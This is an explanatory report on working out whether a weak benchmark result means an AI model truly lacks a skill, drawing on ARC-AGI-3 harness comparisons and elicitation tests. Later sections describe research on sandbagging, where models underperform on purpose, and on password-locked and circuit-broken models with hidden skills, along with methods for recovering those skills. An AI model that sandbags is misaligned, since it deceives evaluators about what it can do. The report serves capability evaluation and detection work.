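Sometimes a model's output reveals that it was trained on the domain. ARC-AGI puzzles are given to language models as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The Google model mentioned earlier was Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at length. Its prompt didn't say which colour each digit stood for, but it used the correct ones. ARC Prize found the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning.

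Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that knew which ten colours the puzzles use but assigned them to digits at random would get two given digits right 1 time in 90. The model's training data almost certainly included ARC data or text about it. The foundation concluded that ARC data was "well represented" in the model, but could not tell whether this was incidental or intentional, or exactly how much it helped.

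A model that reveals ARC-AGI's colour codes may never have practised the puzzles, because the benchmark has been public since 2019 and the model could have learned the codes from programs and discussions on the web. Suppose a model would reveal the codes 90% of the time if its developers had trained it on such puzzles, and 45% of the time if it had only read about them. Seeing the codes then doubles the odds that it had practised. This is useful evidence but far from proof. A private benchmark with unpublished conventions would give much stronger evidence.

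Exposure doesn't guarantee that the skill shows, either. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2. An outside company, Poetiq, then raised this to 54% with software that makes the model refine its answers repeatedly, which increased the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. If T is 50% and the budget allows such software, the skill was latent in a model whose family had very probably seen the puzzles. A forecaster who had set *a* at 0.99 because of the colour codes would have dismissed that latent skill.

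### From signs to a range

The sampling study by Li, Liu and colleagues, described earlier, gives a rough check on how high *a* can go. A model's deployed score divided by its reachable ceiling is approximately the share of reachable questions that it answers by default. For the models in that table, the share ran from 17% to 73% before training on mathematics and from 42% to 86% after it. This is a share of questions, whereas *a* is the chance that a whole score passes T, but it suggests that even deliberate training leaves a fair amount of skill unshown.

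The ranges below are judgements. They assume the default budget of everything up to light fine-tuning.

| What the signs show | Range for *a* |
|---|---|
| The maker says it trained on this kind of task, or several signs point to the same task format | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| The domain has customers and gradable answers, and labs buy environments for it, but no sign concerns this kind of task | 0.4 to 0.7 |
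| No direct sign, but developers train heavily on tasks of similar format, length and reasoning | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The model knows the test's conventions, and there is no other sign | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The domain has customers, but there is no sign of training and no close relative | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| No customers, no sign of training, no close relative and an unfamiliar format | 0.02 to 0.1 |

A larger effort budget should lower all these figures. If the budget included a month of reinforcement learning, many more skills would count as latent, and developers would already have brought out a smaller share of them. A higher T can have the same effect, since default performance may exceed a 30% threshold but not an 80% one.

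ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 falls between rows. The labs had reported scores on its predecessors, wins were easy to check, and the foundation had already released preview games. But nobody pays for a model to play these games, and exploring an unexplained game is quite different from completing a static grid. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 seems reasonable. With little elicitation (e = 0.05), f = 0.02 and no fault in the harness, a low score would reduce a 50% prior to 47% if the value is 0.1 and to 40% if it is 0.3.

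### Assuming neglect because the effort is unseen

A lab could prepare a model for a small domain very cheaply, so forecasters who find no sign of effort may be wrong to conclude that there was none. At the prices above, 1,000 tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training, which adds $2.4 million. The total is at most $4.4 million, less than 0.5% of a $1 billion budget.

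Labs also have reasons to hide the work. Some pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment, and one founder said labs are building more of their environments in-house, which among other things keeps their training priorities confidential. The people producing the data may not know whose model it is for. Managers told the worker in the 凤凰网 feature only that the data was for "the client".

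The remedy is to give hidden effort a probability. Suppose a forecaster finds no sign of work on a domain, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab targeted it anyway. If *a* is 0.80 in that case and 0.05 otherwise, the average is

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

With e at 0.05 and f at 0.02, the likelihood ratio for a low score is then about 0.70 and a prior of 50% falls to 41%. A forecaster who was certain of neglect would have stopped at 48%. (If neglect is itself evidence, the earlier adjustment applies as well.)

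If the weights are public, a forecaster can check more directly by training the model and others built with similar amounts of computing power on the same practice examples. If the model improves much less than the others and ends at about the same level, its developer had probably already trained it on similar examples.

### Overlooking work on related domains

Developers may have brought out a skill without working on the domain itself. In the page-selection table, the model with common-sense pages scored 27.0% on MMLU. Choosing pages that resembled school science questions raised the score to 48.1%, and choosing pages for MMLU itself raised it to 53.0%, so the school science pages gave about four-fifths of the gain.

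Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar on GPQA, a set of science questions with restricted access, and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that was then very new. Leaked questions were unlikely to have helped on either. Newer models still outscored older ones at equal computing power, and training on other multiple-choice questions erased the lead. Developers' work on the format had apparently carried over to tests that few of them could have prepared for directly.

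Spillover is limited and can be negative. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, choosing training pages that resembled GitHub lowered the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 52.3%. Models targeted at those ten benchmarks scored 44.2% on 39 others, compared with 46.3% for models trained with an ordinary filter. Models targeted at the 39 roughly matched the ordinary filter on the original ten, and performance on those ten improved reliably only with more than five targets. A developer's broad training programme is therefore a better reason to expect spillover than one well-funded speciality, unless the speciality closely resembles the task.

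The timetabling forecast did not account for this. Its prior was 66%, largely because timetabling resembles programming and mathematics. But the likelihood ratio of 0.92 came from setting *a* at 0.05, as if developers had never worked on anything similar. The resemblance should also raise *a*, because if it makes a latent skill more likely, it also makes the skill more likely to show already. A low score is then stronger evidence against the skill. The third row of the table suggests a value of about 0.35 for *a*. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.63, which lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 66% to 55%, compared with 64% in the earlier calculation.

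## Checking whether the test let the model show what it can do

Developer effort determines only one of the three chances that make up the sensitivity. The other two depend on how the testers ran the test. They are h, the chance that the setup blocks the skill, and e, the chance that elicitation brings it out. ARC-AGI-3 is a good practice case because several groups ran the same models on its games under different setups in 2026.

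### The games and the score

In each game, the model sees a 64 by 64 grid with cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning, so the model must find out by playing. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them solved every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

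A game is a series of levels, and the model must finish each one before starting the next. The score for a finished level is the ratio of human moves to model moves, squared, so a model that took ten times as many moves as the human would earn 1%. The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and the ratio can't exceed 1.15. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise models that try moves blindly until something works. It stops official runs at five times the human number of moves to save money, and considers the effect on scores negligible.

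That is true for a single level, since a success slower than the cut-off would have earned less than 4%, but the effect on a whole game could be much larger. Suppose a model takes six times the human number of moves on the first of five levels, because it is still working out the controls, and then matches the human on the other four. It would score about 94% without a cut-off, because later levels count for more, but zero with the cut-off, assuming that stopping the model ends the game. This pattern of play is plausible, because frontier models tend to play efficiently once they understand a game.

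A score well below 100% can also reflect ordinary human play. OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so setting T at 50% requires slightly better than average human play.

### A deliberately plain harness

ARC Prize now calls its official harness the Standard harness and deliberately keeps it plain, with no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. It also tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, which hints that the model can leave itself notes.

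OpenAI found two problems with the harness when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. First, the harness discarded the model's reasoning, so after every move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit. ARC Prize describes a GPT-6 Astra replay that runs past 700 frames. In a game that long, the model would no longer see the easy early levels that teach the mechanics.

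Neither problem had been obvious from transcripts. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation went through 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, which was correct, but then kept wondering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. The foundation concluded that the model had trouble turning its observations into a theory. That may be right, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move would also keep starting again. Telling these explanations apart requires the harness code as well as the transcripts. (GPT-5.5's traces came from a separate analysis mode, because the default tests didn't return its reasoning.)

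### Same weights, different scores

ARC Prize now has a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and summarises old turns instead of dropping them. Outside groups have built more elaborate ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. NVIDIA adapted AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up low-level code for graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck.

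| Model | Plainer setup | Other setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, public games, Standard | 38.3%, public games, reasoning kept and old turns summarised |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, public games, Standard | 95.35%, public games, Schema |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2%, semi-private games, ARC Prize's test | 100%, public games, AVO |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7%, semi-private games, Standard | 98.6%, semi-private games, Provider Adapter |
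| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 17.5%, semi-private games, Standard | 98.0%, semi-private games, Provider Adapter |

The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol's better-known score of 7.8% because it comes from the semi-private games. OpenAI's two settings raised the score about threefold when compared on the same games, but comparing 7.8% with 38.3%, which comes from different games, would make the gain look nearly fivefold. The settings also cut output tokens, the units of text a model produces, to about a sixth.

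Schema's results are self-reported and include some selection. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at its second-highest reasoning setting, then used the highest setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. This probably raised the 95.35% result somewhat, but a second attempt can hardly explain a rise from 13.3%. Their higher figure, 98.98%, is weaker evidence about any one model, because Opus 4.8 played first and a stronger model, Fable 5, replayed the games Opus did badly on.

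The comparison for Opus 5 is the least controlled. NVIDIA warns against using the difference to measure AVO's contribution, since the reasoning setting and much of the evaluation setup also differed. The sets of games differed too. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at its High setting. Still, Opus 5 finished all 183 public levels both with AVO and with VISTA, an earlier harness whose design informed AVO's interface, so the high score doesn't depend on one harness.

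GPT-6 Astra provides the cleanest evidence, because the same foundation ran both harnesses on the same hidden games. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best score, at different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap was 36 points at maximum reasoning and about 80 at low. The amount of reasoning hardly affected scores with the Provider Adapter, so under the Standard harness the model may have used some of its extra reasoning to rediscover what it had already known. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing $17,332 at maximum compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

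Each ARC Prize score here comes from a single run, so chance may partly explain the odd result that Astra, with the Standard harness, scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low reasoning. It can't easily explain a gap that appears at all six settings.

What these results show about latent capability depends on the effort budget. If T is 50% on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol reached it with a harness built for the task but not with a change of settings. On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra needed only a change of settings at the three reasoning levels where it had fallen short.

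### Which lost information matters

OpenAI changed two settings at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) separated the effects of different kinds of memory, first in a synthetic test and then on ARC-AGI-3.

In the synthetic test, the model sees a fact early in an episode and later needs it to choose among ten options. Lencevicius compared a harness that keeps the full history with one that drops the oldest turns. With full history, a small OpenAI model chose correctly in all 200 episodes, whether or not it could look the fact up again. When the harness had dropped the fact, the model still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up, but in only 7.5% of episodes if it couldn't, about what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast, with 200 successes out of 200 when it could look the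 fact up and none when it couldn't, because it declined to choose instead of guessing. The same loss of memory can therefore look like random error in one model and refusal to answer in another.

An evaluator should therefore check whether the model can recover information that the harness drops from its context. A programming agent can reopen a file, but a model that has worked out the rules of an unexplained game can't look them up unless it wrote them down. This may partly explain why METR found no advantage in the developers' own harnesses on its suite, if the tasks left most of the necessary information in files.

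Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games, changing one component at a time. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness. Summarising old turns, without inviting the model to take notes, recovered 43% of that gap, or about 27 points. Adding the invitation raised the recovery to 86%, and adding the model's own past reasoning instead raised it to 100%. Notes and retained reasoning therefore partly substitute for each other. These are rough estimates because each game and configuration had only one counted run.

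### Two failures that looked the same

A handcrafted harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0.0% on BP35. Without the harness, the model scored 0.0% on both, so it was impossible to tell from those scores alone which failure outside help could fix.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness lets the model write Python code to search and reorganise the record of its past moves, so it doesn't have to reread a long string of grids. The failure was shallow in the sense that the model could already read TR87's grids and give commands. The harness must have supplied what was missing, probably some mixture of better record-keeping and a suitable strategy.

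Opus 4.6 had the same help with its records on BP35, so poor record-keeping can't have been the only obstacle. The model may have been unable to work out the rules, in which case tidier records wouldn't have helped. Or the harness may have encouraged the wrong strategy for BP35.

How far the second failure should lower belief depends on how often a model that could play BP35 with suitable help would have succeeded with this harness. If it would have succeeded half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and a probability of 50% falls to 33%. If it would have succeeded nine times in ten, the probability falls to 9%. Half the time seems closer, because the foundation found that harnesses which worked on the games their designers had seen often failed on others.

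The foundation also concluded from TR87 that perception and interface format don't limit frontier models on these games. One game can't establish that for all of them, since BP35 may be harder to perceive. But Opus 5 later finished every public game, including BP35, while reading the grids as text, so the text format doesn't make BP35 impossible. It is unknown whether Opus 4.6 could have done the same with AVO.

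### Which setup is fair

ARC Prize mainly objects that task-specific harnesses measure their designers' intelligence along with the model's. Just choosing the right tools for a model can raise its score. The 100% scores on public games are especially open to this objection, since anyone can study those games while building a harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* adds that the public games are much easier than the private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% fit that description. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private games. Until someone explains this reversal, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a public score overstates performance on the semi-private games, or apply a fixed correction in either direction. Whichever set is harder, designers may still have fitted a harness to the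 public games.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings in which people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to reason before replying, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, work the same way. On this view, the Standard harness handicapped the model by removing something it had learned to rely on. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the argument.

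François Chollet partly accepted this argument when he allowed general-purpose settings but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder reports that he acknowledged a "potential parity issue" in using different settings for different companies, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The original test also drew a complaint about parity, because ARC Prize may have used an older type of OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already offered. ARC Prize now reports the Standard and Provider Adapter results separately.

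The result with production settings is the better default for estimating latent capability. Every customer has these settings and switching them on takes almost no effort, so a low score without them mostly reflects h. The Standard result measures only how well the model does when it must decide for itself what to write down. If the budget allows a task-specific harness, its result counts too, but only on games the harness's designers hadn't seen, unless the hypothesis is about the public games themselves.

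Adding tools or features to a harness can fail to help a model or even lower its score. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, whose entry in the 2026 competition used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, found that the model did worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was left to improvise. Lencevicius cites another competitor who added features to a harness one at a time and found that almost every version scored at or below the starting score, within the noise. A low score with an elaborate harness can therefore understate a model's ability, just as one with a plain harness can.

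### Fitting the prompt to the model

A benchmark usually gives every model the same prompt, although companies that use models often tune the prompt for each one. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using five models from 2024 and eight datasets, including school maths, customer help and extracting data from delivery notes. For each model and dataset, GPT-4o suggested changes to the instructions over eight rounds, using at most 15 training examples per round. The researchers kept a change only if it raised the score on separate validation questions.

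The typical gain was two or three points, but a few were very large. On delivery notes, one model's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. The model had been returning empty values because it misunderstood the instructions, and the new prompt moved it from well below two other models to above them. On OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, another model's score rose from 66.4% to 96.8%. Adding worked examples to its original prompt had a similar effect, so it could probably already answer the questions but was giving its answers in the wrong form.

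Some failures had nothing to do with the skill being tested. In one maths problem, a model correctly wrote that 91 trees would be left after 10 years, but the grader took the last number in the reply, 10, and marked it wrong. In a database task, a model surrounded its answer with explanations, which caused a grader error and a score of zero. A better prompt raised the score on the same question to 60%.

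Sadjoli and colleagues emphasise that tuning changed which models ranked highest. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after averaged only 0.23. But five models give only ten pairs to compare, and on some datasets most of the scores were so close that a few questions could reorder them. The researchers also didn't repeat the tuning to see how much the results varied. The large individual gains are better evidence than the average tau. The models are old and none is a reasoning model, so current models may be less sensitive to wording.

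Tuning like this usually makes little difference, so a forecaster shouldn't assume a low score is wrong just because testers did none. Tasks with strict output rules are the exception, because a single misunderstanding can spoil almost every answer.

### The audit list

An audit of a low score should cover six things. The values below are judgements that start from an h of about 0.1 if the testers have published the full setup and 0.2 if they haven't, and an e of 0.05 for a single default prompt.

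| Check | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The harness drops information that the model needs and can't recover | Raise h to between 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Memory | The model can look up whatever the harness drops | Leave h alone |
| Tools | The model lacks tools that the task needs and the budget allows | Raise h to between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Tools | The testers tried several sets of tools or harnesses | Raise e to between 0.3 and 0.5 |
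| Token limits | Most failed attempts ended at a limit on tokens, moves or time | Raise h to between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Answer format | The grader often rejected answers that a person would accept | Raise h to between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Answer format | The testers tuned the prompt for this model | Raise e to between 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Transcripts | The model finds the right idea, then loses it or starts again | Raise h, and check memory first |
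| Transcripts | The model sticks to wrong ideas with all the evidence in view | Lower h to about 0.05 |
| Metric | The score hides successes that the forecaster wants to count | Raise h to between 0.2 and 0.5 |

The last row applies only if T uses a different measure from the published score. If T is the share of levels completed, a model that plays slowly may have the skill despite scoring almost nothing on the benchmark. But if T is a score in the benchmark's own units, slow play counts as part of the failure.

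By this audit, ARC-AGI-3 has a serious memory problem and probably no format problem. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* says that the harness accepts actions as ordinary text or in a structured form, and retries invalid structured replies. The lack of tools matters only if the hypothesis allows them, as it would for a forecaster interested in agents that can write code.

Transcripts can also show that an apparent partial success was luck. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while relying on a false theory that clicking teleported its character. ARC Prize reports that the level was easy enough to pass despite the mistake, but the model kept the same theory on the second level and failed. A forecaster who counted the first level as evidence of the skill would have overestimated the model's ability.

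Problems often overlap, so the forecaster shouldn't add their effects together. In Lencevicius's experiment, notes made up for much of the missing reasoning, and a model may run out of tokens because it has to rethink everything. A sensible approach is to start with the most serious problem and raise h only a little for the rest. Doing the audit before looking at the score also helps, because people search harder for faults when a result disappoints them, and almost any harness has some.

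How much the audit matters depends on how much effort developers put into the domain. Suppose the audit reveals a memory problem that raises h from 0.1 to 0.6, with e at 0.05, f at 0.02 and a prior of 50%. In a targeted domain where *a* is 0.8, the probability after a low score rises from 22% to 41%. In a neglected domain where *a* is 0.2, it rises only from 44% to 48%, because the skill probably wouldn't have shown even with a perfect setup. Evidence of good elicitation matters more in the neglected domain. If h is 0.1 and the audit shows that the testers spent weeks trying different harnesses and prompts, raising e to 0.5, the probability after the same low score is 32% rather than 44%.

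## Running cheap tests that separate the explanations

In the example of a neglected domain with weak elicitation, a low score lowered belief only from 50% to 48%. Studying that score more closely won't help much. A forecaster who needs a firmer answer has to run another test, and the best test is the one whose result would differ most between models with and without the latent capability.

As before, s and f are the chances that the test succeeds with and without the latent capability. If the current belief is p, the average distance that belief will move, counting rises and falls alike, is

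average change = 2p(1 − p)(s − f)

Among tests of equal cost, the forecaster should therefore choose the one with the largest gap between s and f.

A light fine-tuning run might have s = 0.8 and f = 0.05. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The prior odds are 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, so the posterior odds are about 0.19 and the probability falls to about 16%. If it succeeds, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 94%. The average change is 37 percentage points.

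The next table compares four tests, all starting from 48%. The values of s and f are illustrative.

| Test | s | f | After failure | After success | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples per question | 0.60 | 0.20 | 32% | 73% | 20 points |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.02 | 36% | 95% | 19 points |
| Light fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16% | 94% | 37 points |
| Short reinforcement-learning run | 0.50 | 0.05 | 33% | 90% | 22 points |

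Fine-tuning changes belief the most, but the first two tests usually take less work, and success with worked examples would nearly settle the question. It makes sense to start with the easiest test and stop at the first clear success, if the forecaster has already written down what counts as success.

### Many samples per question

The tester picks about 50 questions, asks the model each one 200 times with its usual randomness, and records the success rate for each. This takes little labour, but the fees can be high. On a benchmark as expensive as ARC-AGI-3, most forecasters could afford to sample only a game or two.

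If the model answers many questions correctly in 10% or 40% of attempts, it probably has much of the skill but uses it unreliably. If it gets almost nothing right, either it lacks the skill or a fault in the setup spoiled all 200 attempts.

Lucky guesses can make this test misleading. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts at each problem, the model solved all of them at least once. The researchers propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five kinds of maths problem, the same model was right in 8.3% of attempts overall. It solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time.

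Setting τ at 20% rules out random guessing among 30 answers, but it doesn't rule out correct answers that come from repeating a favourite. A model that always replies "1/2" will be right on every question whose answer is 1/2. To estimate how many correct answers come from such habits, the tester can mark the model's answers against a shuffled key, in which each question has some other question's answer.

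Using the answer key to choose the best of many answers also overstates usable skill. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. The best model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Picking the model most likely to answer each question correctly would remove 54% of the errors on average. Picking the right answer from ten attempts by every model would remove 82% of them and raise the average score to 95.2%.

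These figures show that a single run of a single model misses a lot, but they pool 21 models, so they don't measure any one model's latent skill. They also partly reflect guessing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the score reached 100% when a perfect judge picked from one answer per model, but 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time.

Guessing matters much less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Giving every model ten attempts at each task raised the score from 40.8% to 74.2% and the cost per task from about $2.61 to $123. Part of that gain is usable if a program can check the work, though Fowler and colleagues assume a judge that is free and never wrong.

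Sampling can also miss a skill. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can commit a model to the wrong approach on problems it used to solve only rarely, so the rare correct solutions disappear. A heavily trained model may therefore make the same mistake in all 200 attempts.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The tester adds perhaps five to twenty solved tasks to the prompt, in the benchmark's format but not taken from the benchmark itself. Alternatively, the tester can prefill the answer by writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue. This test takes hours for short questions and days for long agent tasks.

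A large improvement from adding a few examples to the prompt suggests that the model had most of the skill but didn't know the format or the method, because a model can't learn much of a difficult skill from a few examples. To tell format from method, the tester can try a second prompt whose examples use the same answer format for a different subject. If examples about arithmetic raise timetabling scores as much as examples about timetables do, the problem was probably the format.

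Failure on this test is not strong evidence that the capability is absent. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several recovery methods on models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because of their instructions or training. Worked examples helped some models a great deal but made others do worse than with no help.

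### Light fine-tuning with held-out tasks

The tester collects perhaps 50 to 500 correct solutions, trains the model on them and tests it on tasks that were not in the training set. These should include whole types of task as well as individual questions. In a timetabling test, for example, the tester might train the model on passenger services and hold out freight. Outsiders can run this test only if the weights are public or the maker offers fine-tuning as a service.

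Gains on the held-out types help distinguish a skill the model already had from one it was taught. But a skill taught within the effort budget also counts as latent capability, so f only has to account for luck, leaked questions and lenient grading.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of examples, so one failed run isn't enough to rule out latent capability. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned copies of a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points across the collections. Niyigaba and colleagues also found large differences between repeated runs of the same method. A tester should try at least two sources of examples and several random seeds.

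Giving the same examples to a weaker model is a useful control. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. If the examples had contained most of the skill, the smaller models should have gained more. The control isn't conclusive, since larger models may learn more from the same data.

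### A short reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't easily write one. A short run might last a few hundred training steps. As with fine-tuning, a large improvement on held-out tasks counts as success.

The method depends on some attempts already being better than others. With 32 attempts per question, at least one succeeds 81% of the time if the success rate is 5%, but only 3% of the time if it is 0.1%. This is a reason to do the sampling test first. If no sample succeeds and the grader gives no partial credit, the run will probably fail whether or not the skill is latent, so its failure would add little evidence.

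Stopping training too early can also produce a misleading failure. The model that eventually mastered the synthetic puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. After a warm-up that gave partial credit, it spent about 450 more steps with a success rate below 1% before improving suddenly. A tester who stopped after 400 of those steps would have recorded a failure. But the model may learn a new skill in a run that long, and the run may exceed a modest budget, so the template should state the number of steps.

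Wang and Heckel developed a version that gives models equal practice without a training set. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewards the most common answer. If the model answers "appendicitis" in 20 of the 32 attempts, the training rewards those 20 even if the answer is wrong. The second stage therefore mostly makes the model more consistent in giving answers it already favours, and is unlikely to bring out a skill it rarely shows.

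They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After every model had the same practice, the lead almost disappeared, though a version trained on a stronger model's solutions kept an advantage. Some of the narrowing may come from differences in testing methods across the original papers.

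The method also revealed hidden skill in a domain with no training set. On clinical cases where the model must name the disease, Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%. At least one model needed the single labelled example. Without it, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%.

In a comparison on school maths, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, while fine-tuning on a large dataset took 32 times as long. The procedure is poorly suited to writing code, because correct programs can differ and agreement between programs doesn't show that they work. Since the procedure trains the model on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also tested the model on a half of MATH500 that they had held back, and it did almost as well as on the half used for training.

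### Measuring sensitivity instead of guessing it

The sensitivity of 0.8 in the fine-tuning example was a guess. To measure it, researchers need models that definitely have a skill they don't show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers then try to recover the skill without using the password. For each model,

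share recovered = (score after the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the method recovered 80% of the hidden performance. Sensitivity is instead the share of locked models that the method lifts above T. If it lifts eight out of ten, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. Across that interval, the posterior after a failed run could range from 35% to 3%.

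Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked well on tasks with long answers, where a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. If the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, adding more didn't restore full performance. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill, but did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model too weak to find correct solutions. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the procedure is more useful today than the exact numbers.

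In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods for recovering hidden skills. They tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which had further training to divert the internal activity behind the hidden skill. Fine-tuning was the most reliable method and the only one that worked on programming. Worked examples and prefilled answers helped somewhat on multiple-choice questions. Steering the model's internal activity did not work.

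Later studies complicate that ranking. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got steering to work on multiple-choice questions for some of the models from *The Elicitation Game*. They set part of the model's internal activity to its level when the model answers honestly, instead of only adding a push in that direction. Results on programming were mixed, and the method failed on circuit-broken models. It also needs a record of the model performing well, which is hard to get for a skill nobody has seen the model use. Niyigaba and colleagues found that the best method depended on the model and how its skill had been hidden, and that light fine-tuning sometimes recovered less than worked examples did. A sensitivity measured on one kind of model or task may therefore not carry over to another.

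A deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than one that developers neglected. Researchers usually train the model to do the task well before they hide the skill, and the lock can be a simple trigger, such as a password. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

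But a hidden skill can also be harder to recover than a neglected one, because training suppresses it. For the multiple-choice task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to keep answering badly even after seeing a correct example in the prompt. Nothing suppresses a neglected skill, so showing the model the right format might be enough to recover it. Experiments on locked models may therefore understate how often worked examples reveal a neglected skill and overstate how often fine-tuning does.

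### When a further test is worth its cost

A test helps with a decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision. Suppose a company will gain $500,000 from building a product if the model has the latent capability, and lose $300,000 if it doesn't. At a 48% probability that the model has the capability, building has an expected value of $84,000, so the company would go ahead. If it first ran the fine-tuning test and built only after a success, the expected value would be about $184,000. The test is worth up to $100,000, which is far more than light fine-tuning usually costs.

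The same test may not help a safety evaluator who, as in the earlier example, takes precautions at any probability above 10%. The evaluator would take precautions at the initial 48% and still take them at 16% after a failed run, so neither result would change the decision. A single failure would bring the probability below 10% only if the test's sensitivity were at least about 0.89. But if the evaluator had started at 30%, a failure on the original test would lower the probability to 8% and change the decision.

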